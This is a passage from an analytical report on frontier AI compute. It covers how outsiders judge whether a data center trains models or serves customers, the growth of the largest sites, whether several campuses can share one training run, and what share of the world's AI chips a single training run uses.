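| Dedicated fiber to other campuses | Ordinary network connections | Rarely, apart from announcements | Moderate |
| Pattern of power draw | Higher by day than at night | Rarely; the utility has the data | Potentially high, but untested |

A statement from the owner or tenant is the most direct evidence. Amazon has said it reserved all the power at its New Carlisle campus in Indiana for Anthropic to train Claude, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Companies rarely disclose both the user and the purpose. But Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work, so some of the chips there may also serve customers.

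Tenants also change, and a listing may not show earlier ones. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in entries for 2024, before the lease of May 2026, so its user column apparently gives the current tenant. Many sites have no user listed.

Chip type would be good evidence of how a site is used if outsiders could identify chips designed only for inference. For general-purpose chips, it often reflects what the buyer could get. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to order Huawei chips for a data center in Inner Mongolia, and Nvidia's most capable chips can't legally be sold in China, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Memory bandwidth,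 the speed of loading data from memory, matters most for inference, but DeepSeek would presumably prefer Nvidia's chips for training too, so its order doesn't indicate which of the two the site is for.

A single fast network across a site is more informative, because a large pre-training run needs one and inference doesn't. But the network is inside the buildings, so outsiders depend on the company's description. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* advertises 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 "in a single interconnected cluster". Anthropic later leased the site to raise usage limits for customers, and the network is presumably still there. A fast network makes a large training run possible but doesn't show that one is taking place. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* treated the newer campus as capacity for a single training cluster, but by August 2026 three companies were using it, according to Epoch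 AI's *Colossus 2*.

Rack density is also weak evidence of training, because the same dense racks can serve customers. Training clusters pack chips closely to keep the links between them short, and dense racks need liquid cooling. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes dense, liquid-cooled servers as a standard building block at Colossus, but Nvidia's newest systems are dense regardless of their use. Low density is more useful evidence, since it makes a large frontier run unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on could show how a builder plans to arrange the racks.

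Backup generators are the easiest of these signs to check, because diesel engines need air-quality permits that list their number and size. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a power cut erases only the work since the last save, and it doesn't disconnect any customers. A site that only trains models could therefore operate with fewer generators. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is often designed to cover a site's full load, but that some sites, increasingly including the largest, have much less.

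That fits the idea that the largest sites do more training. But the reason could also be cost or a wish to open sooner, and a company with several inference sites could send customers' requests elsewhere during a power cut. The presence of generators is no better a guide. The Federation of American Scientists identified rows of them at Colossus 1 in an October 2025 image, when xAI still used the site itself.

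Distance from users matters even less. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to reach a data center 2,000 kilometers away and return, while a chatbot usually takes seconds to answer. Companies can therefore put inference sites where electricity is cheap. China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program encourages this for all kinds of energy-intensive computing.

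Dedicated fiber between campuses suggests their owner wants them to work on the same jobs. Microsoft says its Fairwater sites have such links, but it lists both training and other AI work among their uses. Cloud companies also connect their data centers for ordinary reasons, and outsiders seldom know how much capacity a cable has or what it carries.

The pattern of power draw might be the best sign of how a site is used, if outsiders could get the data. Pre-training should keep chips busy day and night, with sudden drops when a job fails, while demand from customers usually falls at night. But a developer that produced rollouts during those hours would erase this difference. The average draw doesn't distinguish the two uses either, because Epoch AI's figure for AI data centers, 60% to 80% of capacity, could result from either one.

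Utilities know how a site's power draw changes from hour to hour but rarely publish that data for a single customer. Satellites that measure heat could offer a substitute. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that resolution to show useful signs of heat from buildings. Analysts would need many images taken at different hours and would have to separate the workload's effect from the weather's.

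### Are the missing sites different?

Epoch AI's tracker covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44%, across 86 sites, for September 2026. The estimate for early December is 46%, but the 90% interval is 30% to 79%.

The sites missing from Epoch AI's tracker are probably more likely to serve customers than the ones in it. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts are also missing. A small or old site is unlikely to host a frontier pre-training run, but it can easily serve customers.

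The missing sites could still be used for a good deal of research, such as small experiments and rollouts. Some may belong to companies that don't develop or serve frontier models.

Even the leading developers have many chips at sites that outsiders haven't linked to them. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, the sites that list OpenAI as a user, including two it shared with Microsoft, had about 980,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That is at most 56% of OpenAI's estimated fleet. The figure for Anthropic is about 59%. The remaining chips may be in older cloud data centers, which would be consistent with using them more for inference, or at large sites with unknown tenants.

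The possible bias is modest unless tracked and untracked sites are very different. Suppose half of the compute at tracked sites serves customers, compared with 70% at the others. With 46% coverage, the share across all sites would be 61%, so an estimate based on tracked sites alone would be 11 percentage points too low.

### The largest single site

Incomplete coverage matters less for finding the largest data center, because very large sites are hard to miss. Epoch AI found that the compute at the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. This trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

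| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The latest figure, from Epoch AI, is almost 15 times the first, an average of one doubling every seven months over the whole period, so the record is still on trend.

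The power record has doubled only every ten months because newer chips do more computing per watt. The largest site by power can differ from the largest by compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first in early November, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, with 1,246 megawatts. Abilene has about a fifth less power than New Carlisle but about a quarter more compute, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's less efficient chips.

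For a training run confined to one site, the compute of the largest site on record is a much better upper limit than the world's total. New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's operational compute. At 30% utilization for 100 days, they could perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit precision, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. That is 2.4 to 4.8 times the estimate for Grok 4, whereas the naive world total is 80 to 160 times that estimate. New Carlisle's total is also only about one to two times the 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend in training runs implied for that date.

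Actual runs are likely to use less than the largest site could provide. The site may have several tenants, as Colossus 2 does, and its owner may not have connected all the buildings. Even a developer with a whole site to itself has other work to run there. Meta's Behemoth run, for example, used less than a third of the cluster Meta had described. If OpenAI had given a third of its research chips to one run at the end of 2025, that run would have used about 290,000 H100e, or 62% of the record site's capacity. SemiAnalysis also notes a lag between a data center being ready and its chips being ready, so a site may look available for training before it is.

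Projecting future runs from the record adds another uncertainty, because construction schedules slip. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach 1 million H100e by October, but in late November it was estimated to have 770,000. The QTS Cedar Rapids site in Iowa was due to have 990,000 by mid-November, but two weeks later it wasn't among the five largest sites.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest training run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e if training runs keep growing at the same pace. In the June projections, only Cedar Rapids would be big enough by then, with 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and neither its chip owner nor its user was listed. If it opens late or is split among several tenants, a run of that size would need more than one campus.

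## Can several campuses be counted as one training cluster?

A developer whose largest campus is too small for a training run can spread the run over several campuses. OpenAI and Google have trained models in more than one data center, and the method should work even over thousands of kilometers. But most of the public evidence is about links between campuses, and a company can build a link long before using it for a joint training run.

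### How sites share a batch

The usual method is data parallelism. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. Suppose that two sites have the same type of chip, but one has twice as many. For each batch:

1. The larger site takes two-thirds of the text and the smaller site takes one-third, so they finish at about the same time.
2. Each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters to improve its predictions on that text.
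3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, giving more weight to the site that processed more text.
4. Both sites make the same adjustment, so their copies of the model are still identical when the next batch starts.

The result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so the model should be just as good. But the sites can lose time, because neither can start the next batch until the exchange is complete.

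Developers also split the model itself among chips. According to Nvidia, most ways of doing this require such frequent communication that they work poorly between data centers. Developers therefore keep that traffic inside each site and send only the gradients between sites.

### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI studied whether data parallelism could support a 10-gigawatt training run, about eight times the power Colossus 2 had in late 2026. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. A data center near each plant would connect to a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring. Epoch AI doubts these particular plants would be available but thinks companies could find that much power nearby.

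The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of 72 Blackwell chips, or 9.3 million H100e. That is more than half of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, compared with 2 trillion for Meta's Behemoth. It would use 4 trillion parameters for each token and train on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
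| Peak speed | 51,000 racks × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second | 1.8 × 10²² per second |
| Training compute | peak speed × 30% utilization × 8.64 million seconds | about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
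| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 0.024 seconds |
| Time per exchange | 0.19 + 0.024 seconds | about 0.22 seconds |

Each site adds its gradient to the partial sums from its neighbors and passes them on until every site has the total. If all the chips sat idle during these exchanges, the run would take about 4.5 days longer than at a single site, which is within the 5-day limit Epoch AI had set.

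Each link would need to carry six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the hardware at each site could handle it. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, whose network ports can carry 44 petabits a second in total, and its two links would need 12 of those.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million: $290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion. The estimate doesn't list the optical transceivers, which convert data into light and back. With one at each end of every 800-gigabit channel, the network would need about 345,000 of them. Even at an assumed $10,000 each, they would add only $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the cost of the data centers and racks.

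### Batch size, bandwidth and failures

The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is one of the least certain assumptions. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between campuses, but beyond a certain limit, extra text barely improves each adjustment to the model. Epoch AI extrapolates that limit from experiments suggesting it grows with the square root of the amount of training data. The result is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, which was 63 million tokens.

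Applying the square-root rule to DeepSeek's batch instead gives a batch size of about 730 million tokens, because the imagined run has 135 times as much training data. The delay would then be about 7 days. If developers couldn't use batches of more than 63 million tokens, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds to process, and the exchanges would add 79 days to the run. Faster links could reduce that delay to about 9 days at best, because signals would still need 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.

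The bandwidth might also be lower. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) thought that companies could soon reach about 5 petabits a second between campuses in one region, but only 1 petabit a second between regions. At 1 petabit a second, each exchange in Epoch AI's design would take almost 1.2 seconds, which would add 25 days.

Patel and colleagues expect distance to matter more than bandwidth in the long term, because most of the cost of a cable is in permits and digging, so adding more fiber to the same trench is cheap. Light needs 43 milliseconds for a round trip between the American coasts, which is less than 1% of the 4.8 seconds that a batch takes in Epoch AI's design. Patel and colleagues think this delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary training, which would be true if batches took a fraction of a second.

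All of these delays are calculated as if the chips stop computing during an exchange. In practice, the training software calculates the gradient one layer at a time, starting with the last, so it can send the finished parts while it works on the rest. With perfect overlap, an exchange would cause no delay if it took less time than a batch. At 6 petabits a second, it would take slightly less time even with batches of 63 million tokens. Perfect overlap isn't possible, because the gradient for the model's first layers is ready only at the end of the batch, but Epoch AI's figure of 5 days is pessimistic in leaving out overlap altogether.

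Failures could waste much more time than communication. In ordinary training, one broken chip can force the whole cluster to restart from its last saved copy of the model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. Even with software that drops the affected group of chips and continues with the others, the simulated cluster did useful work only 58% of the time. With 2.4 million chips, this fell to 40%, so a run that would take 100 days without failures would take 250.

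Epoch AI's design has 3.7 million chips, and its 5-day limit doesn't account for such losses. The simulated failure rate may be too high, since the researchers themselves call it aggressive. A single campus with that many chips would have nearly the same problem. Linking campuses adds some equipment that can break, but most of the failures come from the number of chips.

### Synchronizing less often

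Those simulations were part of a test of a new version of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that Google researchers introduced in 2023. With DiLoCo, sites exchange data only after many batches:

1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of batches, such as 30. Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. The sites calculate how far each copy has moved and average the results: Δ = average of (θ − θₘ).
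4. They update the shared model and start again from it: new θ = θ − η × Δ.

The number η sets the size of the update. If η is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. Google's researchers get better models by also carrying over part of the previous updates, a technique called momentum.

Exchanging data every 30 batches reduces the traffic by a factor of 30. In Epoch AI's design, links with the capacity of the MAREA cable would then be enough to keep the delay under 5%. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result is no longer the same as training at one site.

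Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of different sizes, using one to eight copies that exchanged data every 30 batches, and compared their loss with that of ordinary training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model size (parameters) | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
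|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More copies make the result worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was slightly better than one of the same size trained the ordinary way. Charles and colleagues report that DiLoCo also beat ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters, as they had predicted.

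This comparison makes DiLoCo look somewhat better than it should, because a developer with only one campus could also use the extra update step. Under DiLoCo, the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.3% higher with two copies than with one, and 1.5% higher with eight.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a third. If each doubling of copies has the same effect, the reduction would be about 13% for two campuses and about 46% for 23. The reductions could be much smaller for a frontier model if the trend in the table continues.

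The new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also handles failures. Each group of chips trains independently and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines the pieces that arrive in time and doesn't wait for the rest. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, dividing them into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 58% to 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model did about as well on benchmarks under these conditions as with ordinary training. However, the researchers simulated the failures and used only thousands of real chips.

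*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending one 16-bit copy of the model takes 38 to 96 seconds, which is too long to do after every batch. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In Google's tests with Gemma 4, its family of openly available models, those trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

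In another experiment, Google mixed two generations of its own chips in one training run, and the resulting model was about as good as when the faster chips waited for the slower ones. This is useful for linking campuses, since sites that open a year apart often have different chips.

All of these models are tiny by frontier standards. Training 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Startups that train models over the public internet have used more compute. Epoch AI puts their largest pre-training runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but even the top of that range is only around a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

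### What companies have done and announced

Google has been training models across more than one data center the longest. Patel and colleagues say it trained Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in multiple data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, close together, with a combined power of 20 to 200 megawatts. A run of that size could have fit on one large campus.

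*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained in several data centers, but notes that the distances aren't public. GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, so OpenAI split a training run before it needed gigawatts of power. OpenAI's sites could have been a few kilometers apart or in different states.

The clearest example of long-distance training among released models is INTELLECT-1, which is much smaller, at 10 billion parameters. The startup Prime Intellect coordinated its training on chips on different continents. The chips trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

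Nvidia's test is the best public measurement of how much distance slows down ordinary data parallelism. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so training across two sites ran at just over 96% of the single-site speed. To limit the slowdown, each site combined its own gradients first, then sent only the totals to the other site, in pieces, while the chips kept computing.

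Nvidia was testing its own software, and Meta used about ten times as many GPUs for Behemoth as in this test. More sites and chips would also make stalls more likely. But the result was measured on real hardware in separate locations, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a delay of at most 5%.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects the company's two Fairwater sites and will later include others. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for it, some newly built and some acquired years earlier. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, says it is "a network of sites supporting that one job".

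The article describes the network's purpose but doesn't name a model that the two sites have trained together. They couldn't have trained one by the time Microsoft published the article in November 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no chips running until after late January 2026.

### When to add sites together

To estimate the largest single training run, a forecaster should combine two campuses only if the same developer uses both, a dedicated link connects them, and there is evidence that they have been used for the same training job. If a site has several users, only the developer's share should count. These rules don't apply to estimates of total R&D compute, which should include all of a developer's sites.

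Evidence that campuses train together matters more than the efficiency of the link between them, because wrongly assuming that they do causes a much larger error than misjudging the loss. Two equal campuses provide 1.92 times the compute of one with a 4% loss, as in Nvidia's test, and still provide 1.74 times as much with a 13% loss from DiLoCo.

The strongest evidence would be a developer's statement that it trained a particular model at both sites. A developer could keep such a run secret, so this rule will sometimes give too low a figure. If two sites meet only the first two conditions, it makes sense to use the larger site's capacity in the central estimate and their combined capacity in the high one.

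DiLoCo suggests that a dedicated link may not be necessary. In the original DiLoCo experiments, synchronizing every 500 batches reduced performance only slightly. At that interval, if each batch takes 5 seconds, the sites have about 42 minutes to exchange data. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 32 terabits in 16-bit format, so sending it in that time requires only 13 gigabits a second, which a cloud company's existing network could probably carry. If a developer trained a frontier model this way, many more campuses could count toward one run. But the frontier runs known so far to have used several data centers date from a time when, according to Patel and colleagues, every leading developer synchronized after each batch.

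The Fairwater sites meet the first two conditions. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as users of both, and Microsoft says that a dedicated link connects them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Atlanta had 370,000 H100e and Wisconsin 450,000. Counted together, their 820,000 would have exceeded the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus, the largest single site that month. But Microsoft's description of the network's purpose isn't evidence of a joint training run, so the central estimate should count only the Wisconsin site.

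Sharing reduces these figures further. Microsoft says the network supports OpenAI, its own superintelligence team, its Copilot products and other work, but there is no public breakdown of how much capacity each receives. If OpenAI had half of each site, it would have 225,000 H100e in Wisconsin and 410,000 at both sites together. Even in the high case, OpenAI would have less computing capacity for one run than the Wisconsin site contains.

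Some of Google's campuses are better candidates. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading the fiber networks at four sites in Iowa and Nebraska. Three of them, in and around Council Bluffs and Omaha, are about 15 miles apart, and the fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. Google already had software for training one model across several campuses in a region. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four sites had about 440,000 H100e in May 2026, compared with 310,000 at Google's largest single site, in Pryor, Oklahoma. The evidence is indirect, because Google has not said which models, if any, it trained at these four sites together, but it has trained models in multiple data centers before.

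### Will developers need several campuses?

Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single sites as long as they can get enough power. A single site is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, and doesn't require permits to lay cables across several states. It is also safer because future training methods might need more communication than long links can provide. Crusoe, a data-center developer, says a 1.8-gigawatt site it is building in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 gigawatts.

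Utilities have reason to prefer smaller sites, because if an AI company goes bankrupt, they can replace a 300-megawatt customer more easily than a 5-gigawatt one. Requests for grid connections of more than 200 megawatts also take over 55 months to process. Companies can generate their own power while they wait, but when Epoch AI published its analysis, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Epoch expects companies to build clusters of more than 10 gigawatts by linking several campuses of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

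Microsoft put its second Fairwater site far from the first even though neither was close to 10 gigawatts. It says the availability of land and power made this necessary, but it may have chosen separate sites partly because they can also serve different customers. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the two sites would have a combined 1.6 million H100e in February 2027, about two-thirds of the 2.5 million that a training run on the current trend could use late that year.

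## What share of the buildout counts toward training scale?

If OpenAI trained a large model around the end of 2025, the run probably used about 2% of the world's operational AI compute. This estimate combines figures that come mostly from Epoch AI, but nobody seems to have published the combination before, and no one has reviewed it. It applies only to the largest run that one developer is likely to make. The share is larger for a developer's whole research effort or for a run in an emergency.

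### From 16 million H100e to one run

The calculation removes other companies' chips, then the chips that serve customers, then the chips that run experiments and other research.

| Chips counted | Calculation | H100e | Share of operational compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operational AI chips | 20 million sold, less one quarter's sales | 16 million | 100% |
| OpenAI's fleet | Estimated from its 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | 11% |
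| OpenAI's R&D | 50% of the fleet | 0.87 million | 5% |
| One 100-day final run | 10% × 365 ÷ 100 = 36.5% of R&D | 0.32 million | 2% |

The 2% is a share of the chips running at one time. For a forecast that starts from the 20 million H100e sold, the share is 1.6%. For one that starts from all the FLOP the world's chips could perform in a year, it is about 0.5%, because the run lasts only 100 days.

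The calculation assumes that final training runs still take the same share of R&D compute as in 2024, when Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI. There is no newer figure for a frontier developer. The calculation also assumes that one run takes that entire share, but GPT-4.5 took only about 8% of R&D compute spending. At 8%, the run would occupy 0.25 million H100e, or 1.6% of operational compute.

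The estimate of 0.32 million H100e is also based on the assumption that OpenAI had its year-end fleet for a whole year. According to Epoch AI, the fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, and growth at a constant percentage rate gives an average of only about 0.9 million. A run that used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 would therefore have been about half as large, at 0.16 million H100e for 100 days. The year-end figure is much closer to the average for July 2025 to June 2026, which would be only 8% higher if the fleet kept quadrupling every year. The 0.32 million therefore applies to a run around the turn of the year and would be too high for a model that OpenAI finished in the summer of 2025.

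### Comparing the result with known runs

At 30% utilization, 0.32 million H100e could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days in 8-bit precision, or 0.8 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. These totals are 3.3 and 1.6 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate. The trend in training runs implied a figure between the two, about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for the end of 2025. The naive calculation with all the world's chips gave 36 to 73 times the trend figure, and the deductions account for that gap.

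Earlier runs give similar shares. GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in mid-2024. If the world's operational compute tripled in 2024 as well as in 2025, the total in mid-2024 was about 3 million H100e, and the run used 1.3% to 3.2% of it. Counting chips therefore gives about the same share as calculating from spending, though the two estimates aren't independent, because most of the 10% in the spending calculation also comes from GPT-4.5.

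Grok 4 is a more independent check. A run of its estimated size would have kept all 200,000 chips at Colossus busy for 100 days in 16-bit precision, or about half of them in 8-bit. The world had roughly 7 million H100e in operation in March 2025, so the run would have used 1.5% to 3% of that capacity. Unlike OpenAI, xAI must have used half or more of its chips for one model, because Epoch AI estimates that its whole fleet was only about 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024. A small developer that concentrates its chips can match the training run of a much larger one that spreads its chips across experiments and customers.

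It is less clear that OpenAI had one site big enough for the run. The largest site in December 2025, New Carlisle, had 470,000 H100e, but Anthropic was using it. Epoch AI lists 370,000 H100e at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and 250,000 at Abilene. The run would have needed 86% of the Atlanta site for 100 days, or all of Abilene for about 127 days. If a third of the run's compute went to rollouts and OpenAI moved those elsewhere, the rest would have needed only 210,000 H100e on one fast network, which Abilene had.

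Anthropic would not have had this difficulty. Tom's Hardware found that 66% of Anthropic's spending for early 2026 went to research and internal use. If the same share of its chips already did in December 2025, Anthropic had about 0.79 million H100e for this work, nearly as many as OpenAI had for R&D. A training run on 36.5% of them would have used 0.29 million H100e, well under two-thirds of New Carlisle's capacity.

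### A different share for each forecast

The 2% is the right share for testing whether the supply of chips can support an extrapolated trend in training runs, but other forecasts require different shares.

| What is being forecast | Chips to count | H100e | Share of operational compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest run OpenAI is likely to make | Chips in a 100-day final run | 0.32 million | 2% |
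| OpenAI's whole effort to improve its models | All R&D chips | 0.87 million | 5% |
| The most OpenAI could redirect to one model | All R&D chips and a fifth of those serving customers | 1.05 million | 7% |
| R&D at all five leading developers | Half of each fleet | 3.1 million | 19% |

The 5% figure fits the view that progress comes from experiments. It is much more reliable than the 2% figure because it depends only on the size of OpenAI's fleet and how much of it serves customers, and the evidence on both is fairly good.

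The 7% share is the relevant figure for anyone worried about a sudden jump in scale. To reach it, OpenAI would have to stop nearly all other research for 100 days and take a fifth of the chips away from its customers. That would allow a training run of about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit precision, almost 11 times the estimate for Grok 4. If OpenAI also turned away every customer, the share would rise to 11%, the most it could reach unless OpenAI rented or seized more chips.

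Even the 7% would have been difficult to use for pre-training at the end of 2025. That share is more than twice the capacity of New Carlisle and slightly more than the 980,000 H100e at all the sites where OpenAI is listed as a user. A forecaster who doubts that OpenAI could have trained across that many sites, or kept most of the extra chips busy with rollouts, should count less than 7%.

The 19% measures something different, because the five developers don't pool their chips. It is useful for forecasting how fast the whole field finds new methods, if ideas spread quickly between companies. But it overstates the field's combined effort to the extent that the companies repeat each other's work.

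The assumption that half of compute goes to R&D is a guess for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which publish no split between research and serving. Using 66% for Anthropic raises the share of the buildout that counts toward training scale only to 20%. If the five fleets together had 5.3 to 7.5 million H100e and used 40% to 66% of them for R&D, that share would be 13% to 31%.

### Low and high inputs

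The next table changes one input to the 2% estimate at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Value that lowers the share | Value that raises it | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a year's R&D compute in the largest run | 4% | 25% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Length of the run | 165 days | 90 days | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.25 million H100e | 2.19 million H100e | 1.4% to 2.5% |
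| Part of the fleet used for R&D | 40% | 66% | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| World's operational compute | 18 million H100e | 12 million H100e | 1.8% to 2.7% |

The range for OpenAI's fleet is Epoch AI's 90% interval. The range for operational compute assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. For R&D, 66% is Anthropic's recent figure, and 40% allows for the possibility that OpenAI pays less per H100e for inference chips than for research chips. The 4% is the low end of the estimate for GPT-4.5 and about the most that GPT-5's run is likely to have taken. The 25% comes from comparing the trend in training runs with Anthropic's 2026 budget.

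The share of R&D compute that goes into the largest run matters most. Its high value is more than six times its low value, while every other input varies by less than a factor of two.

Setting every input except the run's length to its worst or best value gives a share between 0.4% and 11%. But the errors are unlikely to all shift the share in the same direction, and some of the extreme values are inconsistent with each other. For example, a long delay between a chip's sale and its use lowers the world's operational compute, but it would also shrink OpenAI's fleet, which would have fewer of the newest chips.

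If the errors are independent and each range is treated as a 90% interval, the combined 90% interval runs from about 0.8% to 6%. Knowing the exact size of OpenAI's fleet would barely narrow it. Learning that the run used exactly 10% of R&D compute would narrow it to between 1.4% and 3.2%. Better satellite images and chip counts therefore can't improve this estimate much, but it would improve far more if OpenAI disclosed how many chips its last big run used.

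The high value of 25% is also realistic only for a longer run. At that value, a 100-day run would occupy 91% of OpenAI's R&D chips and stop almost all other research. A 165-day run would occupy 55% of them, or 3% of the world's operational compute.

Converting chips to FLOP adds more uncertainty. Over Denain and Wu's range of utilization for pre-training, the same 0.32 million H100e would perform from 0.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (at 15% utilization and 16-bit precision) to 1.9 × 10²⁷ (at 35% and 8-bit), a nearly fivefold difference. A forecaster who wants a threshold in FLOP therefore needs to know developers' utilization and precision almost as much as their number of chips.

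### Why multiplying medians can mislead

Each central value in the calculation is roughly a median, so the true value is about equally likely to be higher or lower. Multiplying medians gives the median of the product only under special conditions, such as when the errors are independent and as likely to double a figure as to halve it.

Combining the medians of uncertain inputs can understate the total, as one of Epoch AI's own models shows. SpaceXAI certainly had 554,000 H100e at its two Colossus sites at the end of 2025, and the median for its other chips is 61,000. There is also a one-in-three chance that part of a new phase with 278,000 H100e was running. Because that chance is below one-half, the median share of the phase in operation is zero. Combining the medians therefore ignores the new phase and gives 554,000 + 278,000 × 0 + 61,000 = 615,000. Epoch AI instead draws random values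 for all the inputs many times and takes the median of the results, which is 635,000.

The error there is only 3%, but it can be much larger when several inputs are lopsided. Suppose two fractions are each equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 60%. Their medians multiply to 25%, but five of the nine possible combinations give 6% or less, so the true median of the product is 6%.

For OpenAI's run, the shortcut probably gives a result close to the true median, because most of the input ranges are roughly balanced in this way. The average is about a fifth higher than the median, or 2.4%, because the share can't fall below zero but could be several times higher than 2%. The average is the better figure for anyone who needs an expected value, for instance to weigh the cost of a policy.

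The median for OpenAI is also too low as an estimate of the largest run by any developer, because another company may have had a bigger fleet or put more of it into one model. If the input ranges for R&D and final runs apply to all five developers and their errors are independent, there is about an even chance that the largest run occupied at least 0.5 million H100e, which is 3% of operational compute. But the errors are probably correlated. If reinforcement learning has made final runs larger, it has presumably done so at every company. With correlated errors, the figure would be closer to 2%.

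### The estimate for late 2026

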